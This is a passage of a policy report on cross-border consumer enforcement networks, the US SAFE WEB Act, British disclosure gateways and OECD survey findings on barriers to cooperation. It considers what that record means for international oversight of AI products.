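# Cross-border consumer enforcement networks and what their record shows about international AI oversight

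## Why consumer enforcement crosses borders, and who does it

Each country writes its own consumer protection law, which governs how businesses treat the people who buy from them. Consumer authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, enforce it against unfair, deceptive or unsafe commercial practices. But consumers also buy from businesses in other countries. *Cross-border enforcement of consumer law* (Riefa, 2022) cites a United Nations figure of $440 billion for such purchases in 2019. Since the early 1990s, consumer authorities have responded by building enforcement networks, which are standing arrangements for exchanging information and coordinating action across countries.

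### Three separate powers

Suppose a trader in country A sells a worthless subscription to customers in country C, and a payment company in country B holds the records of who paid. When the customers complain, the consumer authority in C needs the power to apply C's law to what the trader did in A, obtain the records from B, and have its decision enforced in A, where the trader keeps the money.

Lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to apply a law to someone's conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience. Adjudicative jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case, is usually a third category. Evidence-gathering was traditionally treated as part of enforcement. In *Will data privacy change the law?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), the law professor Dan Svantesson argued that it should be a separate category, investigative jurisdiction,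 because an agency can look into a complaint without prosecuting anyone or imposing a penalty. He thought the separation would be especially useful for consumer and privacy agencies, which are often best placed to pursue a complaint.

A country often has the power to apply its law without the other two. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its own territory, which covers many traders who sell to its residents. Compelling people abroad to comply is much harder. In September 1977, during an antitrust investigation of the American fibreglass insulation industry, the FTC sent a subpoena by registered mail to the Paris headquarters of the French company Saint-Gobain. France protested that the letter infringed its sovereignty. A trial court still ordered the company to comply, but an appeals court set the order aside.

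Judge Wilkey (1980), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson*, accepted that the FTC could investigate and regulate foreign conduct that affected American commerce. But a subpoena, unlike a notice that a lawsuit has begun, commands a witness to act and threatens punishment, so delivering one in Paris was itself an exercise of American power on French soil. The holding was narrower than this reasoning. It rested on a statute that did not mention service abroad, and Congress had amended that statute by the time of the ruling. Wilkey added that the FTC could have enforced its subpoena after serving a company officer in person inside the United States. Its attempt to serve the subpoena at the New York home of the daughter of the company's delegate did not count. Much therefore depends on whether a foreign company has someone within the country on whom an authority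 can properly serve an order.

A later case resembled the example of the three countries. Abika.com, a Wyoming company, sold background searches on individuals, including records of their telephone calls. A Canadian legal clinic complained to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the company was selling searches on Canadians without their consent. The Commissioner is a data protection authority, a public body that enforces laws on the use of personal data. In November 2005 her office announced that it could not proceed because it had no power to compel an American company to produce evidence. The Federal Court of Canada disagreed in 2007. The judge reasoned that the Commissioner still had the power to investigate even though she could not subpoena a company in Wyoming or enter its premises, and that she could still pursue its sources in Canada.

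The evidence came from the FTC, which had done its own investigation of Abika. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Complaint under PIPEDA against Accusearch Inc., doing business as Abika.com* (2009), the FTC handed over a list of 668 orders from Canadian customers and, later, 800 pages of e-mails between Abika and the vendors who obtained the phone records. The e-mails contained more than 100 requests for the call records of people living in Canada. In July 2009 the office found that the company had broken Canadian privacy law. Nineteen months earlier, in a suit the FTC brought under American law, a federal court in Wyoming had barred Abika from selling phone records without the consumer's consent and ordered it to give up $199,692.71. Canada had used evidence from the FTC to apply its own law to a foreign company, but nobody had enforced a Canadian decision in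 the United States.

Treaties do little to close that last gap for public authorities. Under the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, reprinted in the UK government's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2024), courts in one participating country enforce judgments from another, but only in civil or commercial matters. The convention excludes administrative matters, which would ordinarily include a fine that an authority imposes by its own decision. A civil judgment that compensates customers has better prospects, though the text published by HCCH, the Hague Conference on Private International Law, allows the receiving court to refuse damages that go beyond actual loss. Countries can still recognise more than the convention requires under their national law. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2025), a study for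 the European Data Protection Board, lists the lack of a mechanism for enforcing decisions abroad among the gaps that data protection authorities mention most.

An authority with no power abroad can still act on its own market. Svantesson calls such steps "market destroying measures". They affect the offender's business only in the country concerned, and a company that finds the order unacceptable may leave that market and trade elsewhere. He regards this limited reach as an advantage over attempts to control a business worldwide. It is less satisfactory for customers in country C, because shutting the trader out protects future buyers but leaves the money that earlier buyers paid in A.

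### The networks and the makers of guidance

The widest network of consumer authorities is the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN). It grew out of a 1991 initiative by Denmark's Consumer Ombudsman, and the participating authorities founded it in London in October 1992 as the International Marketing Supervision Network. It took its present name in 2002. ICPEN's *Who we are* lists 21 countries as having joined in 1992, most of them in western Europe. By May 2025, the list annexed to ICPEN's *Memorandum on the Establishment and Operation* (2025) included member authorities from 70 countries and partner authorities, which have yet to qualify for full membership, from 10 more. China's market regulator and the FTC are both members, India is a partner, and Brazil and Russia are not listed.

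ICPEN mainly aims to encourage practical action against "cross-border marketing malpractice". Its memorandum does not cover product safety or the financial soundness of banks, and members do not normally use the network to win redress for individual consumers. The terms are loose, and members "should endeavour to help each other" as far as national law, national practice and their resources allow. An authority that wants help approaches its foreign counterpart directly, because the country holding the yearly presidency is not responsible for arranging contacts. Public statements of the network's position require unanimity. A member that takes no part in ICPEN's activities for a year can lose its right to stand for the presidency or to object to written proposals, but the memorandum sets no penalty for refusing a request for help.

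In return, members get mostly contact and information. ICPEN's *Protecting Consumers Worldwide* (2025) lists conferences, training materials, an annual intelligence report and an annual internet sweep, in which authorities jointly examine many websites for the same practice. More than 35 member authorities also share econsumer.gov, where consumers file complaints about foreign traders. According to ICPEN's *eConsumer.gov*, each participating authority can see the complaint data for its own country.

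The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network (CPC Network), which joins the consumer authorities of the European Economic Area, is based on binding law. A 2017 European Union regulation obliges those authorities to assist one another, guarantees each of them a minimum set of powers and restricts their grounds for refusing a request. Under binding cooperation of this kind, an authority must help unless it can justify refusing, whereas under voluntary cooperation it can choose whether to help, within the limits of its own law. Riefa points out that the regulation does not address enforcement against conduct beyond the EU's borders.

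Authorities can cooperate usefully without a duty to do so, and a duty does not guarantee useful cooperation. The FTC helped the Canadian office outside any binding network and supplied most of the evidence against Abika. Kastlová found that data protection authorities leave unused much of the room that existing law gives them for international cooperation. Even willing authorities cannot pass on confidential material where national law forbids it. A memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how authorities intend to cooperate, is usually not binding and cannot give them the missing legal power.

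Data protection authorities have a voluntary network called the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN). According to ICPEN's *Consumer protection around the world*, the governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, called for its creation in June 2007, and authorities began exchanging experience through a website the following summer. GPEN holds workshops, keeps a directory of enforcement contacts and coordinates privacy sweeps. Authorities can also share documents on a restricted website, but Kastlová notes that they are generally not meant to post non-public material from particular investigations there. GPEN's work overlaps with that of consumer authorities because one business practice can both mislead buyers and misuse their data, and some agencies, including the FTC, pursue both. GPEN has been an observer at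 ICPEN since 2017.

The OECD and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) do not enforce consumer law themselves. The OECD adopted guidelines on cross-border fraud in 2003, revised its recommendation on electronic commerce in 2016, and in 2021 published a toolkit for governments that want to change their laws so that consumer authorities can cooperate. UNCTAD oversees the United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection, which the General Assembly revised in December 2015, and gives governments a place to discuss them. It also collects information on national systems in its World Consumer Protection Map, which by its own count covers 119 countries for 2025–2026. The guidelines and the recommendation are soft law, meaning standards that governments endorse without being legally bound by them.

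No binding worldwide treaty on consumer enforcement exists. By 2021, negotiators at the World Trade Organization had drafted an article requiring members to outlaw misleading online practices. Riefa doubts that it would help much in actual cases, because only states can bring disputes there, so consumers and consumer authorities could not enforce the rule directly. She is also wary of making a general treaty the priority, because negotiations would be slow, governments might see common rules as a threat to their sovereignty, and agreement might require weaker standards. She prefers to bring legal systems closer together without making them uniform, with the help of shared databases, memoranda of understanding and joint work through ICPEN. That is a sensible view of what authorities can achieve soon, but a request outside a binding regional system would still depend on what two national laws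 allow and on whether the receiving authority chooses to spend time on it.

### Where AI comes in

In AI oversight, consumer authorities act against both misuse and unsafe deployment. AI misuse means using an AI system to cause harm, for example by cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. Unsafe deployment means releasing or operating an AI product without adequate protection against foreseeable harm. In a misuse case, the authority is looking for a fraudster who may be anonymous and have no assets within reach. In a deployment case, the company is usually known, and the authority is more likely to have trouble obtaining internal records or changing a product that the company runs from abroad.

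Consumer law reaches both without needing to mention AI, because many of its rules are what Riefa calls horizontal, applying across all commercial sectors. A company that exaggerates what its chatbot can do is making a misleading claim, just as it would be if it exaggerated the power of a vacuum cleaner. Rules on unfair practices can cover dark patterns, such as designing an AI companion app to push users into payments they did not intend. In some countries consumer law also includes product safety and liability for defective products, so it can apply when an AI product injures someone. ICPEN, the widest network, excludes product safety, so some of the most serious consumer harms from AI may fall outside its remit. In a 2026 survey reported in Consumers International's *World Consumer Rights Day*, 85% of respondents said that their country's product safety system worked poorly or only partially.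 The 55 responses came from the federation's member organisations in 45 countries, so the figure reflects consumer advocates' judgement and does not measure how many unsafe products reach buyers.

The consumer record is relevant to AI because an AI service can easily be spread across borders as in the three-country example, with the developer in A, the server logs in B and the users in C. Consumer authorities have worked on that problem for more than thirty years, mostly with voluntary tools. The comparison is weaker for severe dangers. Consumer authorities often start from complaints, after people have lost money or privacy, whereas a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would require action before anyone was harmed. Government AI safety institutes start from tests of models for such dangers.

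### What the evidence can establish

Legal texts establish what authorities may or must do. The ICPEN memorandum is good evidence that members have undertaken to try to help one another, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Surveys of authorities are better evidence of what happens in practice. Half of the authorities that answered the questionnaire for Kastlová's report had cooperated formally with an authority in a third country at most once in the previous five years. But such surveys are usually small (18 authorities answered this one), and the officials who answer them have their own reasons to ask for more powers and staff.

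Agency counts of complaints and requests measure activity. A rising number of complaints may mean more fraud, or only that more people know how to complain. A sweep gives an idea of how common a practice was on the sites authorities chose to check, but they must do further work to establish that a particular trader broke the law or later stopped. Case histories are better for tracing cause and effect, since they can reveal who supplied which evidence and whether it changed the result, as the FTC's files did in the Abika case. However, they overrepresent successes, because agencies have more reason to publicise a success than an unanswered request. The CPC Network is the closest thing to a test of binding cooperation, but its authorities also enforce a shared body of European consumer law. If they cooperate more readily than ICPEN's members do, the legal duty to cooperate may be only part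 of the reason.

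## What the laws allow authorities to share

An authority that investigates a company obtains confidential material, such as customer lists, contracts and internal e-mails. National law usually forbids the authority to share this material, because companies would resist its orders more if rivals could read their answers, and because some of the people under investigation will turn out to have done nothing wrong. The prohibition also covers sharing with foreign authorities, even those with good reasons for asking, unless the legislature has made an exception for them, which lawyers call an information gateway.

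The US Federal Trade Commission Act protects confidential commercial information and documents, data or testimony that the FTC obtained by legal order. The agency's rules extend this protection to material that a company marked as confidential and handed over voluntarily in place of such an order. Until the end of 2006, the FTC could share protected material from its consumer cases with other American law enforcement agencies but not with foreign ones.

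*The US SAFE WEB Act* (FTC, 2005), a proposal to Congress, describes the consequences of prohibiting the FTC from sharing some evidence with foreign agencies. The FTC and a Canadian agency might be investigating the same Canadian telemarketer, but the FTC often could not share what it had learned through civil investigative demands, its main tool for compelling people to produce evidence. In another example, a composite of real cases, FTC staff spend months tracing a spammer to the Netherlands, but the spammer then moves to Russia. A Russian agency is willing to open a case but cannot act because the FTC may not show it the file. The FTC chose these examples to argue for a new law, so they do not show how often the prohibition changed the outcome of a case.

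### Passing on files the FTC already holds

Congress responded in December 2006 with the *Undertaking Spam, Spyware, and Fraud With Enforcers Beyond Borders Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2006), known as the US SAFE WEB Act. The FTC had modelled its proposal on powers that US securities and commodity futures regulators already used to cooperate abroad.

In the earlier example, a trader in country A sells worthless subscriptions to customers in country C, and the payment company keeps its records in country B. Suppose B is the United States, and the FTC has already investigated the trader and has copies of those records. The consumer authority in C wants to see them.

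An agency may make a request if it belongs to a foreign government and has the power to investigate or enforce civil, criminal or administrative law. Courts, provincial agencies and multinational bodies made up of states qualify. Private parties do not, so the legal clinic whose complaint began the Abika case could not have applied. A government institute that tests AI models but has no investigative powers would probably not qualify either. The Act also excludes agencies from any country that the US Secretary of State has found to repeatedly support international terrorism.

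According to the FTC's *U.S. SAFE WEB Act Information Sheet*, a guide for foreign agencies, the authority in C begins by e-mailing the FTC's Office of International Affairs for a form. On the form, the authority explains where its powers come from, what the trader did, which law the trader may have broken and how many people were harmed. It also describes the material it wants and how it will use it. Finally, it lists any help it has given the FTC and states whether it intends to use its best efforts to help in future.

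Before the FTC releases protected material, an official in C must certify that the authority will keep it confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. The authority must also identify a genuine legal basis for keeping the material confidential, which could be difficult in a country where the public or the trader has a broad right to see official files.

The Act limits the kinds of case for which the authority may use the material. Cases under foreign laws against fraudulent or deceptive commercial practices qualify. Other practices qualify only if the authority shows that they are "substantially similar" to something one of the FTC's own laws prohibits. The FTC can also share material to further its own investigations. It can support other foreign criminal cases if the Attorney General approves and a mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries covers the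 offence.

The worthless subscription easily passes this test. So would an advertisement that exaggerates what a chatbot can do, because the claim is deceptive. A company's failure to file a safety plan under a foreign AI law is harder to fit, because the authority would have to find a similar prohibition in the laws the FTC administers. The gateway therefore works best for AI cases that resemble ordinary consumer cases.

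The FTC set out its internal procedure in *Access Requests From Foreign Law Enforcement Agencies for Consumer Protection Materials* (Federal Register, 2007). The Office of International Affairs collects the certificate and makes a recommendation, and the Bureau of Consumer Protection must approve before the request goes to the FTC's General Counsel, who normally decides. If either office disagrees with the General Counsel's proposed answer, the commissioners decide. When the FTC grants a request, it sends a copy of the certificate to whoever supplied the material, unless the foreign agency asks it not to. Because this notice comes with the decision, the company can't use it to object beforehand.

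Whatever the foreign agency certifies, the Act does not let the FTC share material from antitrust cases. If the foreign investigation concerns a bank, the bank's American regulator must agree before the FTC shares material. The 2007 procedure covered only protected material that the FTC received on or after 22 December 2006, the day the Act became law.

### Gathering new evidence for a foreign agency

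Suppose instead that the FTC has no file on the trader, and the company still has the payment records. The FTC then has nothing to share, so the authority in C needs investigative assistance, where the FTC uses its own powers to gather evidence for a foreign authority. Before 2006 it could not do this either. The FTC's 2005 proposal gave the example of a foreign agency that wants testimony from a spammer's former employee who now lives in the United States. The FTC could not order the employee to testify, even if the testimony would have helped American consumers.

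The Act lets the FTC use all its ordinary investigative powers on behalf of a foreign agency that asks in writing. In practice, it mainly sends legal demands for documents or other evidence. The FTC says it has obtained information this way from e-mail and telephone providers and domain name registrars. Their subscriber records have helped foreign agencies confirm who was running a scam and find more victims. FTC lawyers can also ask a federal court to appoint them to collect evidence for a foreign tribunal, but in criminal matters only when the Attorney General has referred the request.

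It is enough for the authority in C to be investigating fraud, deception or some other practice substantially similar to one that the FTC's laws prohibit. It does not have to show that the trader broke American law, which matters in this example because the trader is in A, all the buyers are in C, and the only American involved is the company that processed the payments. The FTC's information sheet states the test more strictly, requiring conduct that resembles something that would violate a law the FTC enforces, but the U.S. Congress expressly removed any need for a violation of American law.

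New demands put the FTC to more trouble than copying a file, and they impose a burden on an American company that may have done nothing wrong. Congress accordingly told the FTC to consider "all relevant factors" before agreeing, and named three of them:

- whether the foreign agency has agreed to help the FTC in return, or will do so
- whether helping would harm the public interest of the United States
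- whether the practices have injured a significant number of people or are likely to.

The Act treats these as considerations for the FTC to weigh, although Kastlová describes them as conditions. An agency that cannot promise help in return may therefore still receive it. Because the Act covers likely injury, a foreign agency does not have to wait until people are hurt, which would be important in a case about a dangerous AI product. A practice that seriously injured one person would fare poorly on the number of people harmed, and "public interest" is broad enough to cover almost any reason for refusing a request. Even when a request satisfies every test, the Act permits the FTC to help but does not require it.

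The FTC does not regulate banks, so it cannot use these powers for a foreign case against a bank. However, the U.S. Code allows it to demand information from a bank to investigate a business outside banking. If the payment company in the example were a bank, the FTC could still ask it for the trader's records.

A demand can also defeat its purpose if the recipient warns the suspect. In 2005 the FTC reported that many internet providers had said they would notify the target before complying, even where no federal law required it. The agency often chose not to send the demand, because a warned target could vanish and move its money abroad. Under the Act, the FTC can ask a judge to order the recipient not to disclose the demand. The judge can do this only if the recipient is not itself under investigation and there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause a type of harm listed in the Act.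 The first order lasts up to 60 days, and the judge can extend it by up to 30 days at a time, to a maximum of nine months.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

Many countries set stricter conditions for helping. Under a rule of dual unlawfulness, an authority may assist only if the conduct would also break a similar law in its own country. Kastlová gives the example of Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who can share information only about conduct substantially similar to conduct that would break Canadian privacy law. The American test uses nearly the same words, but it compares the practices that two sets of laws prohibit, while the Canadian test requires a judgement about the conduct in each case.

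Reciprocity can also be an absolute requirement. The Swiss data protection authority may cooperate formally only with a foreign authority that guarantees equivalent help. The French authority can assist investigations or share information from its files only if the foreign ministry has concluded a binding international agreement. Under the SAFE WEB Act, if a foreign agency shows that its law requires such an agreement before it can help, the FTC may negotiate one. The Secretary of State must approve both the start of negotiations and the final agreement.

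Dual unlawfulness stops a government from helping to punish its own people for something it considers lawful, and reciprocity stops an authority from spending its budget on partners who give nothing back. But both rules also exclude cases of real harm. A country that has just begun to regulate AI may have no equivalent of the foreign law at issue, and a new regulator may have no power to gather evidence for anyone else, so it has nothing to offer in return.

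Voluntary arrangements can loosen these rules only slightly. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States take part in the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement, under which data protection authorities may ask one another for help. Its terms do not expressly limit requests to conduct that both countries prohibit. But the Canadian commissioner must still apply the stricter test in the Canadian statute to any information the office shares.

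### Material from abroad and conduct abroad

The FTC also needs information from foreign agencies, which will hesitate to send it confidential files if an American journalist, or the suspect, can obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress therefore exempted these files from compulsory disclosure if the foreign agency made confidentiality a condition of sending them. The exemption also covers consumer complaints from other foreign sources on the same condition. Congress can still demand the material, and the FTC must still obey court orders in cases that it or the US government brought.

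The FTC is a civil agency, but the Act lets it send evidence of a possible federal crime to the Attorney General, so a foreign agency's evidence could end up in a criminal trial. When the FTC negotiates memoranda and agreements, it must try to ensure that American prosecutors can use material from foreign criminal investigators. Before sending anything, a foreign agency whose own law restricts how others use its files would need to settle whether prosecutors may use them.

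Under the Act, the FTC also has jurisdiction over unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if important parts of the conduct took place there. The injury test covers a foreign company that deceives Americans, and the conduct test covers an American company that deceives only foreigners. The conduct test matters to other countries because many of the largest AI developers are American.

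The legal remedies include repaying victims in any country, but the FTC has been less able to recover money since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, on which the agency had long relied for refunds, did not authorise them. In its report to Congress on the SAFE WEB Act, the FTC (2023) asked lawmakers to restore that power. The SAFE WEB Act lets the agency pay towards lawsuits in foreign courts, which may help it reach money that a trader keeps abroad, but the foreign court still decides under its own law.

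### An expiry date in 2027

These provisions are temporary. Congress has extended the Act twice, most recently in 2020, and it now expires on 30 September 2027. When it expires, the statutes it amended will read as if Congress had never passed it, according to the text of the extension in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *To Extend the Undertaking Spam, Spyware, and Fraud Enforcement With Enforcers Beyond* (2019).

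The FTC would then lose its authority to give foreign agencies protected consumer files or to issue demands on their behalf, and the material those agencies send would lose its special protection. The effect on the FTC's reach over foreign conduct is less certain. The FTC argues that its jurisdiction over foreign commerce depends on renewal, and it has relied on the Act to defeat challenges from foreign companies. But when it proposed the law in 2005, it described the part on jurisdiction as confirming a power it already had. Without the Act, it would probably keep claiming that power, and defendants would have a better argument against it.

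Expiry would also weaken promises the United States has made elsewhere. Under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, American companies can receive personal data from Europe if they publicly commit to certain privacy principles. Kastlová quotes the FTC's promise to help European data protection authorities enforce those principles, using the SAFE WEB Act in appropriate cases. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles dangerous goods, would keep its similar powers because Congress granted them in a separate law in 2008, as the FTC noted in later testimony.

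The FTC asked for permanent authorisation in 2023, when Democratic appointees ran it, and repeated the request under Republican leadership in a January 2026 report on cyberattacks. Miller (2026) reported the renewed request that February in *Cross-border fraud crackdown an ongoing priority, FTC tells Congress*. The agency has an interest in keeping its powers, but support from both parties' appointees suggests that the Act is not very controversial. The Act could still lapse if Congress runs out of time.

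### Memoranda and the British rules

The FTC says its memoranda of understanding with foreign consumer agencies affirm that the parties are able and willing to work together and intend to share information and assist in investigations. Typical terms commit each side to its "best efforts" so far as its laws, policies and other important interests allow, which leaves plenty of room to refuse.

A memorandum can still save time. Under the SAFE WEB Act, an agency can promise confidentiality in advance, so two agencies can agree on the wording once instead of for every case. A memorandum can also include several countries. Compliance Week reported on one between the FTC and the consumer authorities of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, which is open to others. It covers exchanging complaints, coordinating enforcement and sharing information about defendants and their assets.

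The FTC and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority signed their own memorandum in 2019. Its value depends on national laws. The relevant American law is the SAFE WEB Act. The main British restriction is Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002. It forbids public authorities to disclose information they obtained through their consumer and competition work if it concerns a living person or an existing business, and an official who does so commits a crime.

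Part 9 also contains the gateways that allow disclosure, including one for disclosure with consent and another for disclosure to foreign public authorities. When Parliament passed it in 2002, the foreign gateway covered criminal investigations and the civil enforcement of laws that corresponded to British ones. The British authority had to consider whether the matter was serious enough to justify disclosure, whether the other country adequately protected personal data, and whether it protected people against self-incrimination. It also had to consider how disclosure might harm a company's legitimate business interests. A minister could block a disclosure if the investigation belonged more properly in Britain or in a third country.

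British law thus leaves more to an official's judgement of each disclosure, while the American rules on existing files rely more on certificates and fixed conditions. Investigative assistance differs in a similar way. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets British regulators gather evidence for their foreign counterparts and gives the Secretary of State a role in authorising that help, whereas the FTC decides most requests itself. Ministerial involvement makes a minister politically accountable for using British powers on behalf of a foreign state, but it adds a step, and fraudsters can move money during the delay.

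### Sharing complaints by consent

The complaint website econsumer.gov avoids part of the problem because consumers who report a foreign trader agree that authorities in other countries may see the report. Kastlová explains that authorities can use the platform to exchange complaints and investigative information with the express consent of whoever contributed them. Participating agencies also sign confidentiality agreements, so sharing a report with another country does not make it public.

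The reports go into Consumer Sentinel, a secure complaint database that the FTC maintains for law enforcement agencies to search for patterns and suspects. The FTC does not settle individual disputes. Fifty similar complaints about a subscription from several countries could justify an investigation, even though each one may look like a misunderstanding on its own. The SAFE WEB Act supports this design by exempting complaints from compulsory disclosure if they arrive through a reporting system that foreign agencies help sponsor.

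Consent works well for complaints because the consumer wants the authorities to act. A buyer in C can hand over a receipt and a description of what happened, but only the trader can consent to the release of its bank records or internal e-mails, and it has no wish to. Competition authorities often overcome this problem by asking companies for confidentiality waivers. A company seeking approval for a merger has a reason to grant one, unlike a fraudster. An AI developer may grant a waiver to get a quick answer from several regulators, but it will also have trade secrets to protect.

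Econsumer.gov is therefore a useful model for handling reports about AI from users and perhaps from outside researchers. An authority that needs a developer's safety tests would still have to either persuade the company to provide them or find a legal power to obtain and share them.

### The OECD's advice to legislators

The OECD has tried to persuade governments to create those powers. In a non-binding 2003 Recommendation on cross-border fraud, it asked member countries to work towards letting their consumer authorities share information and assist foreign investigations, with safeguards for confidential material. It also urged them to ensure that these authorities could act against domestic businesses that cheat foreigners and foreign businesses that cheat domestic residents. The SAFE WEB Act did much of this for the United States in 2006.

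The OECD's 2021 *Implementation toolkit on legislative actions for consumer protection enforcement co-operation* reports that consumer agencies in many countries still lack the legal authority to cooperate fully. The toolkit is for agencies that need to convince their own governments to legislate. It sets out possible legislation on investigative powers, enforcement outcomes and methods of cooperation, and an annex gives examples of cases and laws from OECD members and partner economies.

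A good reason to encourage several countries to legislate together is that each country that closes the gap in its own law can offer reciprocity, which makes its partners' laws more useful. Similar legislation should also make the similarity tests easier to pass, though authorities would still need staff to answer the requests.

### From permission to use

A law can allow broad cooperation and still go unused. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, data protection authorities are to take "appropriate steps" to provide international mutual assistance, including help with investigations. Kastlová thinks this clearly allows cooperation but is unsure whether it requires any without a further agreement. Most of the authorities she surveyed seem to read it narrowly, and most of the European ones said they knew of no provision in their law that enabled or required such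 cooperation.

The FTC counted 175 instances of sharing protected information under the SAFE WEB Act by 2023. But Cybersecurity Dive's account of the FTC's January 2026 report described only "limited interactions" with agencies in China and Russia, and little or no direct cooperation on ransomware and other cyberattacks. The FTC had no contact with Iran or North Korea, which the Act bars it from helping because the United States lists both as sponsors of terrorism. The Act contains no such bar for China. At a conference in Washington in 2024, officials from a Chinese consumer agency proposed negotiating an agreement on voluntary help with investigations, but the two sides did not pursue it.

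## What authorities say prevents cooperation

Some authorities seldom use the powers they have to cooperate, and others want to cooperate but don't have the power. Several organisations have asked them why. The most detailed survey of consumer authorities is the OECD's *Consumer Protection Enforcement in a Global Digital Marketplace* (2018). In May 2017 the OECD sent a questionnaire about powers, experience and difficulties, and 31 countries replied, including six that were not then members (Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Lithuania, Peru and Russia).

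### Money and legal power

One question listed six possible barriers to international cooperation and asked how serious each one was. Twenty-eight countries answered it:

| Barrier | Always | Frequently | Seldom | Not a barrier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate resources | 18% | 50% | 14% | 18% | 47 |
| Lack of legal power | 25% | 18% | 46% | 11% | 44 |
| Privacy and data protection | 14% | 25% | 57% | 4% | 42 |
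| Confidentiality of information | 14% | 25% | 57% | 4% | 42 |
| Incompatible legal systems | 11% | 32% | 50% | 7% | 41 |
| Language | 11% | 25% | 39% | 25% | 34 |

For the score, the OECD gave three points for each "always", two for "frequently" and one for "seldom", so the maximum was 84.

Inadequate resources ranked first, with 19 of the 28 countries saying they were always or frequently a barrier. A lack of legal power ranked narrowly second, and the two would have tied if one country had changed its answer on legal power from "not a barrier" to "always". Seven countries said a lack of legal power was always a barrier, compared with five for resources.

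Limits on legal power also divided the countries more sharply than privacy or confidentiality did. They were a constant obstacle for a quarter of the countries, but seldom or never a problem for more than half. One would expect this split if some countries had already passed laws like the SAFE WEB Act and others had not. Most countries said that privacy and confidentiality were seldom barriers, though only one said that privacy was never a barrier, and only one said so of confidentiality.

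The questionnaire did not ask which resources authorities were short of, so the answers could refer to investigators, translators or money for lawyers. The authorities' annual budgets for consumer work ranged from $40,000 to $285 million. Finland's authority had 18 full-time employees working on consumer protection, and the FTC had 637. In a small office, a single foreign request can take an investigator away from domestic cases to help people in another country. An AI regulator with new powers to help its foreign counterparts would face the same difficulty if it had no staff to answer their requests.

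A lack of legal power can limit enforcement and remedies as well as the sharing of files. In the OECD survey, 84% of countries said their authority could act against a domestic business that harmed foreign consumers, but some attached conditions. The French authority could not act if the business had harmed no French consumers and had carried out any part of the practice abroad. Only 52% of countries could provide remedies to foreign victims.

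Among authorities, 77% said they could act against a foreign business that harms domestic consumers. The FTC did so regularly, but others said such cases were rare. Italy had no legal way to collect a fine abroad, and Canada had trouble enforcing orders against companies with no Canadian affiliate.

### What authorities can share

The OECD also asked authorities what they could give a foreign counterpart on request. Almost all (97%) could share public information, and 90% could share details of a particular domestic company, such as its address or internet domain registration. While 87% could share consumer complaints with some information removed, only 52% could share them in full. Just over half (54%) could share compelled evidence, meaning material obtained by legal order.

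The limit on sharing complaints matters because many cases begin with one. Every country that answered a question about how investigations begin said that complaints from individual consumers had led its authority to open one. A foreign investigator who receives a complaint without the consumer's name cannot call the consumer to ask for a receipt or a statement. Some countries blamed privacy law for the restriction. Others needed the consumer's consent, or wanted the foreign authority to give a strong reason for wanting the information and to protect it.

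Many authorities can compel evidence that they cannot pass on. About three quarters could compel information from third parties, though one of them needed a court's approval. In the earlier example of the worthless subscription, the authority in country B might be able to demand the payment company's records for its own investigation but not send them to the authority in country C. Yet 77% said they could assist a foreign investigation of a domestic business, though for some of them that assistance presumably excludes handing over compelled evidence.

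### How many have cooperated

Far more countries have arrangements for cooperation than have used them to act together. In the OECD survey, 93% had a legal framework or other arrangement for working with foreign consumer authorities, 71% had coordinated an investigation with a foreign authority, and half had taken joint or coordinated enforcement action.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the authorities cooperated. Authorities were asked whether they had *ever* done these things, so one case many years earlier counted as much as regular joint work. Separate national investigations that ended in similar orders could also count as coordinated action. Canada said that its authority ran parallel cases with foreign counterparts rather than taking joint enforcement action, and that coordination tended to mean agreeing on timing and sharing information.

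The figures are also hard to interpret because 16 of the 31 countries belonged to the EU's binding CPC Network at the time. The OECD noted that some European countries seemed to have based their answers on cooperation within that network, while others reported difficulties outside the EU. The figures therefore mix legally required and voluntary cooperation. The OECD concluded that many of the efforts involved only a few countries or a single region, and that it could not tell how often formal arrangements led to actual cases.

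In a more recent World Bank survey, only around half of the consumer authorities that responded had arrangements that allowed joint investigations with foreign counterparts, according to the OECD's *Working together across borders to protect and empower consumers* (2024). Many of the arrangements behind the 93% may therefore allow only less demanding cooperation, such as exchanging general information.

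UNCTAD's World Consumer Protection Map covers more of the world, using information that governments supply. Drawing on it, the OECD reported in 2024 that 43% of the 82 jurisdictions with data, or about 35, had experience of cross-border cooperation. The OECD's own survey also produced a figure of 43%, but that is the share of countries that called incompatible legal systems always or frequently a barrier.

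UNCTAD's *Report on Cross Border Cooperation* (2022) put the map's figure at "less than 43%" and specified that it covered cooperation on enforcement. Since 35 out of 82 is 42.7%, the OECD was probably using much the same answers two years later. The figure does not distinguish between a single exchange and years of joint cases. eTrade for all's *More international cooperation needed to better protect consumers* (2021), a news item on an UNCTAD-led website, said cooperation was mainly among developed countries. That would help explain why the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy, found more cooperation in its own survey.

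UNCTAD's *World Consumer Protection Map* (2026), a presentation to government experts in July, announced a revised questionnaire for the map, covering digital markets and AI, but gave no new figure for cooperation.

### Powers that nobody has used

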